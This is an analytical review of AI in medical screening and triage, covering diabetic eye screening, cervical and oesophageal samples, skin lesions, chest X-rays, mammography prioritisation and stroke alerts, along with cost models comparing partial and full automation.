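Outside breast screening, some services already let software close cases that no person has seen. Scotland has done this in diabetic eye screening since 2011, and a Chinese cervical screening programme has done it for several hundred thousand women. The results of dividing cases between software and people in this way vary considerably, depending mainly on how many different findings an image could show and how common they are.

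### Eye screening, where one disease matters most

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment prevents much of the sight loss this causes. British programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes aged 12 or over, and most of the photographs show no disease. Graders look for one main condition, and an eye specialist examines any patient they suspect has it, so a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary appointment.

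The Scottish software, known as an autograder, follows fixed rules instead of learning from examples. It closes cases whose photographs show no sign of retinopathy and passes the rest, including those with photographs too blurred to judge, to human graders. The review *Diabetes and artificial intelligence beyond the closed loop* reports that British autograders are acceptably safe and produce useful savings.

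That record did not transfer easily to England, where programmes take two photographs of each eye instead of Scotland's one. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, published in 2011, tested the software on 8,271 screening visits in south London. The software detected at least 98% of disease that needed referral and would have removed 26% to 38% of visits from the graders' queue. *Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Tufail, Rudisill and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of the software on photographs of 20,258 patients from another London programme, but that version classed every patient as diseased or ungradable, so it would have saved no work. Two other products did better in the same test, detecting 93.8% and 85.0% of disease that needed referral. A service has to test the software on its own photographs,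 even if it has worked well nearby.

Outside Scotland, people still grade every photograph in the British diabetic eye screening programmes. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the committee does not currently recommend automated grading. The committee opened a consultation in May 2026 because, according to AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026), new evidence suggests that some systems are as effective as human graders. Optician's *UK considers introducing AI diabetic screening tool* describes two options under discussion, using AI to screen patients before any human grading or to replace the first human grader.

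*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff photographed each patient's retinas, and the software decided, without a human grader, whether the patient should see an eye specialist or return in a year. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The FDA authorised it that year. The software fully automates the screening decision, but specialists still diagnose everyone it refers, so the overall process is still coarse-to-fine.

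Autonomous AI may help mainly by getting more patients examined, rather than by improving accuracy. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-through for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 164 young people with diabetes were either offered an AI examination during a diabetes appointment or referred to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. Autonomous reading may also save money, though a cost comparison in Singapore favoured keeping human graders for the referred cases.

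### Cervical samples

Laboratories have used software to read cervical samples since the 1990s. A slide contains tens of thousands of cells, and a few abnormal ones may be the only sign of a lesion that could become cancer. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested two commercial systems in a randomised trial of 73,266 samples from the English screening programme.

The software scanned each slide and chose a few areas for a person to examine. If that person saw anything abnormal there, they examined the whole slide. Otherwise, the slide counted as normal. Two-thirds of the samples had both an assisted and a manual reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women.

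Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for lesions serious enough to treat (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). If manual reading finds 79 of every 100 such lesions, assisted reading finds about 73. Specificity was slightly higher and readers worked 60% to 80% faster with assistance, but Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing assisted reading.

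One of the systems could also mark slides as needing no further review. This worked much better than choosing which areas a person looked at, even though no person would check those slides. Among routine samples, it would have missed fewer than 1% of the serious lesions. This is probably because the software closed only the slides it rated clearest, but chose areas on every slide, including the hard ones. A person who sees only part of a slide also cannot correct a bad choice of area, which is the same weakness that a strict shortlist has.

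Newer software has performed better. Bao, Bi and colleagues (2020), in *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, followed 703,103 women in a Chinese programme that had too few people trained to read slides. Trained readers examined every slide the AI called abnormal and a random 10% of those it called normal, so most women had only the AI's reading. Among the 98,549 women whose slides had both readings, AI-assisted reading was 5.8% more sensitive than manual reading and slightly less specific. However, only women with an abnormal result from at least one of the two readings were examined further, so the study did not count lesions that both had missed.

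Since 2019, laboratories in England have automated the coarse decision in another way. They first test each sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and people examine the cells only if the virus is present. This test settles far more cases without anyone examining the cells than the MAVARIC software could. Disease is also much more common among the remaining samples, so an AI that screens out normal slides is now less useful.

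### Oesophageal samples and skin lesions

Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, can lead to cancer. To be tested for it, patients can swallow a small sponge on a string, which collects cells as a nurse pulls it out. A pathologist then examines two slides of those cells. One slide shows whether the sponge reached the stomach, and the other is stained to reveal cells typical of Barrett's.

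In *Triage-driven diagnosis of Barrett's esophagus for early detection of esophageal adenocarcinoma using deep learning* (2021), Gehrung, Crispin-Ortuzar and colleagues trained software to judge both slides. They combined the results into eight classes, based on the quality of the sample and how clear the evidence of disease was. On slides from two earlier trials, covering 2,331 patients, automating the low-priority classes would have cut pathologists' work by 57% with no loss of accuracy. In a later study by another team, *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett's esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning in histopathology* (2024), a similar split would have cut their work by 52%.

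Both results come from simulations on stored slides, but asking two questions is a good idea, because a sample with no Barrett's cells is reassuring only if the sponge passed through the right part of the gullet. An AI that closes cases therefore has to recognise an inadequate sample as well as a healthy one, just as the eye software has to recognise a blurred photograph.

In the NHS, general practitioners send patients with a suspicious mole or patch to an urgent skin cancer service. Some hospitals photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens and use software called DERM to sort the images. If DERM classes a lesion as harmless, the patient can leave the urgent service without seeing a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence,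 including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

DERM can assess only the lesions that someone chose to photograph. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person may notice a melanoma elsewhere on the body, but a study that checks DERM's results against the photographed lesions would not count that melanoma as missed.

### Chest X-rays, where "normal" covers many findings

Certifying a chest X-ray as normal means ruling out a tumour, pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a broken rib, an enlarged heart and a misplaced tube. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, add that doctors have no agreed definition of "normal". An image that would be worrying in a young adult may be unremarkable in an older patient with chronic lung disease. But a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray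 looks normal.

The Danish studies that made autonomous reporting a serious proposal also show that it would save radiologists only a limited amount of work. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran commercial software on the X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients. Three chest radiologists had judged 72% of them abnormal. The software detected 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays.

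The original hospital reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. This figure probably exaggerates the software's advantage, because a radiologist who knows why the patient came may deliberately leave out an old scar. Critical findings are a fairer test, and the reports' rate for those was 93.5%.

The team next looked for the best threshold, using X-rays from 1,961 patients. As the researchers lowered the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% and then 98%, the share of unremarkable X-rays it could close rose from 24.5% to 47.1% and then 52.7%, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. Lowering the sensitivity to 99% closes about 165 more unremarkable X-rays and 11 more with a real finding. Lowering it again to 98% closes only 41 more unremarkable ones and another 12 with a finding. Nearly a quarter of the extra X-rays closed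 in that second step would be closed wrongly, so it is hard to see why a hospital would lower the sensitivity to 98%.

An AI set to miss as many abnormal chest X-rays as the radiologists did would do more harm, because more of its misses would be critical. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* reports critical misses of 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for radiologists when both had a sensitivity of 87.2%. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner explains that radiologists take the clinical situation into account and the AI does not. He concludes that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than the radiologists it replaces.

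Prospective work has since confirmed that the saving in ordinary hospitals is modest. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran software at five NHS sites for a year without showing its output to anyone treating the patients. The software classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 misses that mattered clinically.

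Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, which they calculate by dividing the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays. A service that wants to close cases should instead divide by the 12,422 X-rays that the AI would have closed, which gives 0.25%, or 1 in 400. That rate may still be acceptable, but it is five times the published figure.

### Why a low miss rate can mislead

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective, and concluded that AI is ready to sort chest X-rays on its own. The rates below are calculated from the counts in the review.

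| People X-rayed | X-rays with an abnormality | AI would close | AI's sensitivity | Abnormal among those closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Preventive checks, Moscow | 45% | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,090 |
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 61% | 28.6% | 97.6% | 1 in 20 |
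| Hospital patients, Denmark (Plesner and colleagues) | 72% | 8.5% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

The Indian software missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet the cases it closed look about as safe as those closed in Moscow and far safer than those closed in Denmark, because so few of the people X-rayed in India had anything wrong. If every X-ray there had been closed unread, 1 in 334 would have been abnormal, and the AI cut that rate only to about a third. The Danish software was much better at finding disease, but most of the hospital patients whose X-rays it read had some disease.

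The Moscow figures need care too. The study, which Vasilev also led, lists no false alarms among 575,549 X-rays. It also implies that 45% of people attending preventive checks had an abnormal chest, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The researchers most likely treated every AI-referred X-ray as truly abnormal. That would inflate both the sensitivity and the specificity, though the 290 misses among the closed X-rays may still be a fair count.

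The review's average of 42.3% of X-rays closed is described as weighted, but it is the plain average of the 12 datasets, so a dataset of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. The average also uses 28% for the Danish study, which is the share of normal X-rays that the AI closed. It should have used the share of all X-rays, which was 8.5%.

Companies have had the most success in settings where most people are healthy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink, software with European approval for autonomous reporting, in preventive checks for workers and drivers. Hospitals gain less. *A holistic approach to implementing artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a hospital where about 45% of chest X-rays are normal and AI can automate the reports for about a fifth of those, or 9% of the total, which is very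 close to the Danish result. Nash and colleagues explain that Britain's law on medical radiation still requires a person to sign every report.

### A trial of reordering that saved no time

If a hospital cannot safely use AI to close many chest X-rays, it can use the same software to move the suspicious ones up the queue. This seems worth trying for lung cancer, because patients often wait weeks for a diagnosis and can become too ill to treat.

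*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved X-rays it flagged as possibly abnormal up the worklist for immediate reporting, and on the other days it left the order unchanged. Radiologists could see the AI's marks every day, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the reading order.

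| Median time | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| X-ray to urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| X-ray to start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but none of the later differences was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers did not change either. The AI had marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people with lung cancer, so poor detection cannot explain the lack of change.

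Even the 13 hours may overstate the benefit. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from prioritised and ordinary days must often have waited in the same queue. A flagged X-ray could then move ahead of one from the comparison group and delay it, which would widen the difference between the groups without making the service faster overall.

The trial also shows that early results can mislead. In 2024 the researchers presented interim findings, which AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported as faster progress to CT, but the full data did not confirm this.

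### How much a flag can save

A simple queue shows why the result should not be surprising. Suppose a team reads 20 X-rays an hour, day and night, and the AI flags a fifth of them. A patient whose X-ray arrives behind N others normally waits N/20 hours. If the AI flags it, only the flagged X-rays ahead of it matter, so the wait is a fifth as long. In general, the flag saves

(1 − share flagged) × X-rays ahead / X-rays read per hour

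Suppose also that the CT scan, clinic visit and biopsy take another 44 days after the report.

| X-rays ahead | Wait without a flag | Wait with a flag | X-ray to diagnosis without a flag | X-ray to diagnosis with a flag | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 44.0 days | 44.0 days | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 10 hours | 46.1 days | 44.4 days | 4% |
| 5,000 | 10.4 days | 2.1 days | 54.4 days | 46.1 days | 15% |

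AI triage can save almost no time when the queue is short. The middle row is close to LungIMPACT, where removing the wait for a report would have brought the diagnosis forward by only two days out of 46. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten days.

The formula also implies that each flag saves less time when the AI flags a larger share of X-rays. If the AI flagged 60% instead of 20%, each flag would save half as much time.

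Flags help more when the backlog is long, as in the last row. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a simulation of such a backlog, where reordering cut the average delay for critical X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7. Normal X-rays waited 13 days instead of 7.5, so any disease the AI had missed among them would have been found later.

These figures hold only if saving time on the report also makes the diagnosis earlier, and it may not. If the CT department books patients into fixed appointments, a request that arrives half a day earlier will often get the same appointment.

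### Reserving the next step

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, which used no AI, did lead to faster diagnoses. The radioX trial, reported in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned clinic sessions at a London hospital to immediate or standard reporting by radiographers. In the immediate sessions, the radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left and offered anyone with a suspicious result a same-day CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 in the standard sessions.

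The median turnaround for standard reports was only one hour, so faster reading alone cannot explain a gain of a month. The patient was also still in the building, and a scanner was available. The size of the gain is uncertain because only 49 people in the trial had lung cancer. LungIMPACT had more than ten times as many, but its prioritised patients were not offered a same-day CT scan. Only 88 of them had one, compared with 84 patients without prioritisation.

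When a service changes several things at once, it is hard to tell what the AI contributed. The Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG, 2024) found that NHS Grampian reduced the time to CT when it introduced AI as part of a wider change to its lung cancer pathway, but called the effect on treatment inconclusive. Woznitza and colleagues describe what appears to be the same evaluation and note that the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway. *The RADICAL Study*, a larger University of Glasgow study of AI prioritisation, has evaluated 87,000 chest X-rays, but most of its papers have not yet been published.

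*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at a San Francisco hospital for patients with little or no insurance. The researchers used Mirai, software that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to have breast cancer within a year. They set the threshold to flag roughly the 10% of women at highest risk, and it flagged 525 of 4,145 (12.7%). On certain days, a coordinator offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if the radiologist found something, further imaging the same day. The researchers compared the 100 women who accepted with the 410 flagged women who came on other days.

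| Median time from mammogram | Fast-tracked women | Flagged women on other days |
|---|---|---|
| To the result | 13 minutes | 192 minutes |
| To the end of further imaging | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| To biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

Reading the mammogram at once saved three hours of a five-week delay. Almost all the rest of the time saved came from doing the further imaging on the same day, which the hospital managed for 26 of the 31 women it recalled. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, because the hospital could hold places for a tenth of its patients without noticeably changing other women's waits, but could not have done so for half.

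Radiologists recalled a larger share of the fast-tracked women (31.0%) than of the flagged women on other days (21.5%). Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more willing to ask for more images when they knew that a woman was at high risk and she was still there. Of the 30 recalled women who completed the further imaging, six had cancer. Seven of the 24 women without cancer also had a biopsy.

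Mirai also failed to flag eight of the 25 women whose cancer was detected by screening, so they had to wait as usual. The comparison of waiting times for women with cancer includes only six fast-tracked patients and ten others, but the gap is large (a median of 5.6 days to biopsy compared with 73.6) and unlikely to be due to chance.

### Alerts for strokes and brain bleeds

In emergencies, a few minutes can matter, and the person who reads the alert may be the one who acts on it. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that introduced stroke software at four Houston hospitals in random order. When the software detected a blocked artery in the brain, it alerted the treating doctors on their phones. Among 243 patients treated by clot removal, the time from arrival to the start of the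 procedure fell by about 11 minutes. In LungIMPACT, the 13 hours saved brought no measurable benefit, because the alert went to the person writing the report and the rest of the pathway stayed the same.

For brain bleeds, the benefit of AI triage depends on how long the scan would otherwise have waited. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018), an AI upgraded routine head scans to urgent. It upgraded 94 of 347 scans, 60 of those 94 showed a bleed, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. Doctors had not thought these scans urgent, so they would otherwise have waited for hours. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) studied almost 10,000 scans at an American hospital and found that similar software improved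 neither reporting times nor accuracy.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Where AI closes some cases without an expert, the share of cases that are abnormal explains much of the difference between settings. Definitions of "abnormal" vary, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

| Setting | Cases with an abnormality | Cases the AI would close |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, Spanish trial | Under 1% | 64% |
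| Chest X-rays of visa applicants | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| Eye photographs, south London | 7% needed referral | 26% to 38% |
| Chest X-rays, five NHS sites | About 47% | 20% |
| Chest X-rays, Danish hospitals | 72% | 8.5% |

In eye screening, about nine in ten visits involved no disease that needed referral, yet the software closed at most 38% of them. It sent graders every photograph with any trace of retinopathy, as well as those of poor quality. Graders could dismiss these quickly, so the programme accepted a smaller reduction in workload in return for very few misses. The same approach would take hospitals more work with chest X-rays, because each referred X-ray still needs a full report.

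MAVARIC failed for a different reason. Its software limited what people could see in the cases they were supposed to decide, so its errors caused them to make errors too. The Chinese programme instead gave people the whole slide whenever the AI flagged it as abnormal.

When AI was used to reorder the reading queue, its accuracy mattered less than which step kept patients waiting. A hospital can identify that step before buying an AI system by timing each step for its recent cancer patients. If the report accounts for two days of a 46-day wait, as in LungIMPACT, the money would probably do more good spent on CT appointments.

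## Working out whether full automation would cost less

Full automation saves the most staff time, but it requires an AI accurate enough to work without an expert. Whether it costs less than splitting the work between the AI and experts depends on how much that accuracy and the AI's remaining errors cost.

Li and colleagues model this choice as an organisation deciding how accurate an AI to pay for. Greater accuracy saves labour roughly in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. But each improvement takes more data and computing than the last, so stopping short of full automation often costs least.

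### From uncertainty to hours of work

In the model, the cost of a task is:

Total cost = labour cost without AI × (1 − δr) + cost of the AI

Here δ is the share of working time that an AI could in principle take over, such as the time spent on the visual part of the job. The labour substitution ratio, r, is the share of that time the AI actually replaces. Li and colleagues estimate r using two measures from information theory.

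Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the image. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is zero if only one answer is possible, and ln 8, or 2.08, if there are eight equally likely answers.

Cross-entropy loss measures how much uncertainty is left after an AI or expert has judged the image. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the AI or expert gave to the correct finding. If an AI narrows eight findings to two, always including the correct one, and gives each a probability of 50%, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. An expert who gives the correct finding a probability of about 90% each time has a loss of 0.10.

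The ratio compares the uncertainty the AI removes with the uncertainty an expert would remove:

r = (entropy of the task − AI's loss) / (entropy of the task − required loss)

If the required loss is 0.10, the shortlist of two gives a ratio of (2.08 − 0.69) / (2.08 − 0.10), or 0.70. If visual work takes up half the total working time, the AI saves 35% of the total. An AI that reaches the required loss by itself has a ratio of 1 and saves 50%, because someone still has to do the non-visual half.

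Suppose a hospital spends $4 million a year on this job and could buy any of three AIs. The prices below are invented, and costs are in millions of dollars a year.

| Findings the AI leaves | Loss | r | Labour | AI | Total | Total if ten hospitals share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight (no AI) | 2.08 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Four | 1.39 | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0.70 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
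| One, as reliably as an expert | 0.10 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

A hospital that pays the full cost of the AI should stop at the shortlist of two, because moving from there to full automation saves $0.6 million in labour but costs $0.9 million. If ten hospitals share the cost, each pays $0.09 million for that last step, and full automation is cheapest. Full automation would also be cheapest for a hospital paying the full cost if the price of AI fell by just over a third.

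### Who pays for the AI

Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size, training time and number of possible answers to measure how quickly costs rise with accuracy. On tasks with two answers, a small system replaced 80.4% of the visual labour and a medium one 91.1%, measured against perfect accuracy. The medium system used four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation. On tasks with 500 answers, the same increase in data and computation raised the share from 35.1% to 75.1%, so a larger system is more worthwhile when there are many possible answers.

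Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, from inspecting luggage to classifying animals. They surveyed 3,778 people to estimate the normal error rate for each task. They call the respondents domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required only two years' work experience and familiarity with the occupation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many visual decisions each task involves and how much of the task is visual, and five researchers checked its answers. The results are therefore better evidence about the economy as a whole than about any one medical task.

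If each firm builds its own AI, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by labour cost. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the cost of development.

Engineers alone would cost about $3.49 million over five years. A hospital that saves 35% of the time on a task would have to spend roughly $2.2 million a year on that task to recover that cost. The estimate comes from an IBM forecasting project, so it excludes the cost of clinical trials and medical approval.

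When one system serves the whole economy, automation is worth its cost for 99.6% of the same work. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of this and partial automation for 3.8. Even then, the work accounts for less than 4% of all American pay, since most jobs involve little that computer vision could do.

This weakens Li and colleagues' main conclusion that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support that conclusion when each firm builds its own AI, but mostly not when firms share one. Hospitals are closer to the second case because they usually buy diagnostic software from companies that sell it to many others. The cost of developing the AI is therefore not a good enough reason to expect partial automation to last in diagnosis.

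### Testing the assumptions on a screening service

The ratio assumes that an expert's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. Li and colleagues support this with psychology experiments from the 1950s, in which people took longer to respond as the entropy of a choice rose. Those responses took moments, whereas a radiologist has to search a whole image even when it is almost certainly normal.

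The invented screening population shows how much this matters. With cancer on 700 of 100,000 mammograms, the entropy of "cancer or no cancer" is 0.0417. After the AI has closed 60,000 cases and referred 40,000, the average uncertainty is 0.0363. After double reading, it is 0.0225. Taking double reading as the required standard, the ratio is

(0.0417 − 0.0363) / (0.0417 − 0.0225) = 0.28

The formula predicts that the AI will save 28% of reading time, but the AI removes 60% of the readings. Radiologists read clearly normal mammograms faster, so the saving in hours is smaller than 60%, but probably still well above 28%. The formula counts little saving from the removed readings because those women were already very unlikely to have cancer, even though radiologists would otherwise have had to read their mammograms.

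The formula can instead overestimate the time saved by shortlists and advice. In the experiments by Cresswell, Agarwal and their colleagues, shortlists did not make people consistently faster, and AI predictions made radiologists slightly slower. Even an AI that removes uncertainty saves no time if the expert still examines the whole image. The formula therefore seems likely to make shortlists look better than closing cases, although closing cases saves time more reliably in practice.

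Li and colleagues also assume that AI and human work are perfect substitutes, so that an expert can take over exactly where the AI stops. Experts cannot do this if they misjudge how much the AI's output adds to their own reading. The AI may also make a mistake that nobody later in the chain of decisions can correct, and the formula does not include the cost of such mistakes.

Li and colleagues set the model's target at the accuracy people normally achieve and give no value to exceeding it. They argue that an AI as good as a person will usually become affordable before a better one does, so the model should still predict when automation starts. That is reasonable for predicting adoption but not for choosing a screening design. In MASAI, radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers, but the model would count only the readings they saved. It would therefore undervalue partial automation,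 because people and AI found the extra cancers by working together.

Matching average human accuracy may not be enough either. The AI's misses may be more serious than those of human readers, as Plesner and colleagues found with chest X-rays, and a hospital that ignored this would automate too much.

Finally, the model assumes a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out the extra patients autonomous eye screening can reach, though reaching them may be its main benefit.

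### What falling AI prices change

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

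If the whole cost of the AI fell 13-fold a year, full automation would become the cheapest choice for the hospital in the earlier example in about two months. But in the model of Li and colleagues, running a trained system is a small part of the cost, and much of the rest goes on engineers and labelled images, which do not become cheaper just because computing does. They also assume that the price of computing falls by a factor of only 1.22 a year. Cheap AI would change their result much more if a general-purpose model could read the images without special training, because the hospital would then avoid most of the development cost.

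Estimates of how fast prices fall also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices roughly halve each year. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu estimates the trend in posted prices across 3,208 models.

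Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate more text for each task and customers pay by the amount of text. The estimates depend on which benchmarks are used, and leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual trend by about two-thirds. For a hospital, the price per completed task is the more useful measure. A hospital also cannot switch to the cheapest new model every few months, because it has to test each one on its own images and set a new threshold.

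None of these studies measured the price of medical imaging software, and a low price does not make an AI accurate enough to work alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Office work is a poor guide to reading mammograms, but a cheap AI can also be too inaccurate there, because more computing cannot find a cancer that is invisible on the image.

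Falling prices therefore undermine the argument that partial automation will last because accuracy is expensive. They have much less effect on the argument that people should stay involved because the AI's errors are expensive. The next two comparisons are based on this second argument.

### Eye screening in Singapore

*Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of grading retinal photographs, using data on 39,006 people with diabetes screened in Singapore in 2015. Human graders alone cost $77 per patient per year. Full automation cost $66, and a semi-automated design, in which people graded only the cases the AI referred, cost $62. Only the two AI figures come from a simulation.

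The semi-automated design cost less than full automation because people removed most of the AI's false alarms. The review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* gives the specificity as 81.8% for full automation, 99.6% for the semi-automated design and 99.2% for human graders. If 900 of every 1,000 patients are healthy, full automation sends 164 of them to a specialist and the semi-automated design sends four.

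The $4 difference per patient adds up to $4,000 per 1,000 patients, among whom the semi-automated design avoids 160 unnecessary visits. If each visit cost $25 less, full automation would cost the same as the semi-automated design. A modest improvement in the AI would also close the gap. At an invented price of $100 a visit, the AI would have to avoid 40 of its 164 false alarms, raising its specificity from 81.8% to about 86%. The software in the American trial by Abràmoff and colleagues correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. That figure may not hold in Singapore, where the patients and the definition of disease are different, but it suggests the 2020 ranking could already be out of date.

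*Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*, another review, confirms that the specificity of the automated model had the greatest effect on the cost difference. The costs of human graders and information technology also affected it. A lower price for the AI would make little difference to the choice between the two designs, because both use it on every patient.

The comparison also gives all three designs the same sensitivity, 89.9%. This favours the semi-automated design, in which both the AI and the graders must recognise the disease. If the AI refers 89.9% of patients with disease, the design can detect 89.9% only if the graders recognise every one of them. But graders working alone also detect only 89.9%, so they and the AI would have to miss exactly the same patients. If the graders missed even 5% of the patients with disease whom the AI referred, the semi-automated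 design would detect about 85%, and the $4 saving would be less attractive.

AI can reduce screening costs even where human labour is cheap. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* estimates that grading costs $1.45 per patient with AI and $3.21 with an ophthalmologist, and finds AI screening cheaper overall. It compares AI only with ophthalmologists and with no screening, not with a semi-automated design. With the accuracy figures from Singapore, having ophthalmologists check the AI's referrals would cost about $0.82 per patient screened, or $5 for each unnecessary visit avoided. A semi-automated design would then be cheaper than full automation as long as a specialist visit cost more than $5.

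The cheapest design for a health system can still lose money for the clinic that has to buy it. In *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading*, Muoio puts the human work in Singapore at roughly two minutes per case. A small clinic might never recover the cost of new software by saving two minutes per case. The first review also lists a study by Chen and others that found existing payment arrangements unfavourable to adoption in private practices.

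### Mammography in the United States

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision-making in screening mammography*, compare the same three choices for a healthcare organisation that wants to minimise its own costs. Their formulas amount to:

Radiologist alone = reading every case + follow-up tests + legal costs of missed cancers

Split = AI fee + reading the referred cases + follow-up tests + legal costs of missed cancers

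Full automation = AI fee + follow-up tests + legal costs of missed cancers

As the AI improves, the lowest-cost option usually changes from radiologists alone to splitting cases between radiologists and the AI, and then to full automation. If disease is rare and the radiologists are not very accurate, it can change directly from radiologists alone to full automation. "Rare" here means a prevalence below the cost of a follow-up divided by the cost of a missed cancer, or about 0.16% with the paper's lower estimates.

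Ahsen and colleagues tested the model on 25,657 mammograms and 18 algorithms from an international contest. When AI and legal costs were low, a split using the best algorithm reduced the cost per mammogram from $498 to $344, a saving of 31% (their abstract gives 30.1%). When those costs were high, the saving was 17.5%, and a split was worthwhile with only the four best algorithms. They seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same data they used to calculate the savings, which would make the savings look larger than they would be in practice.

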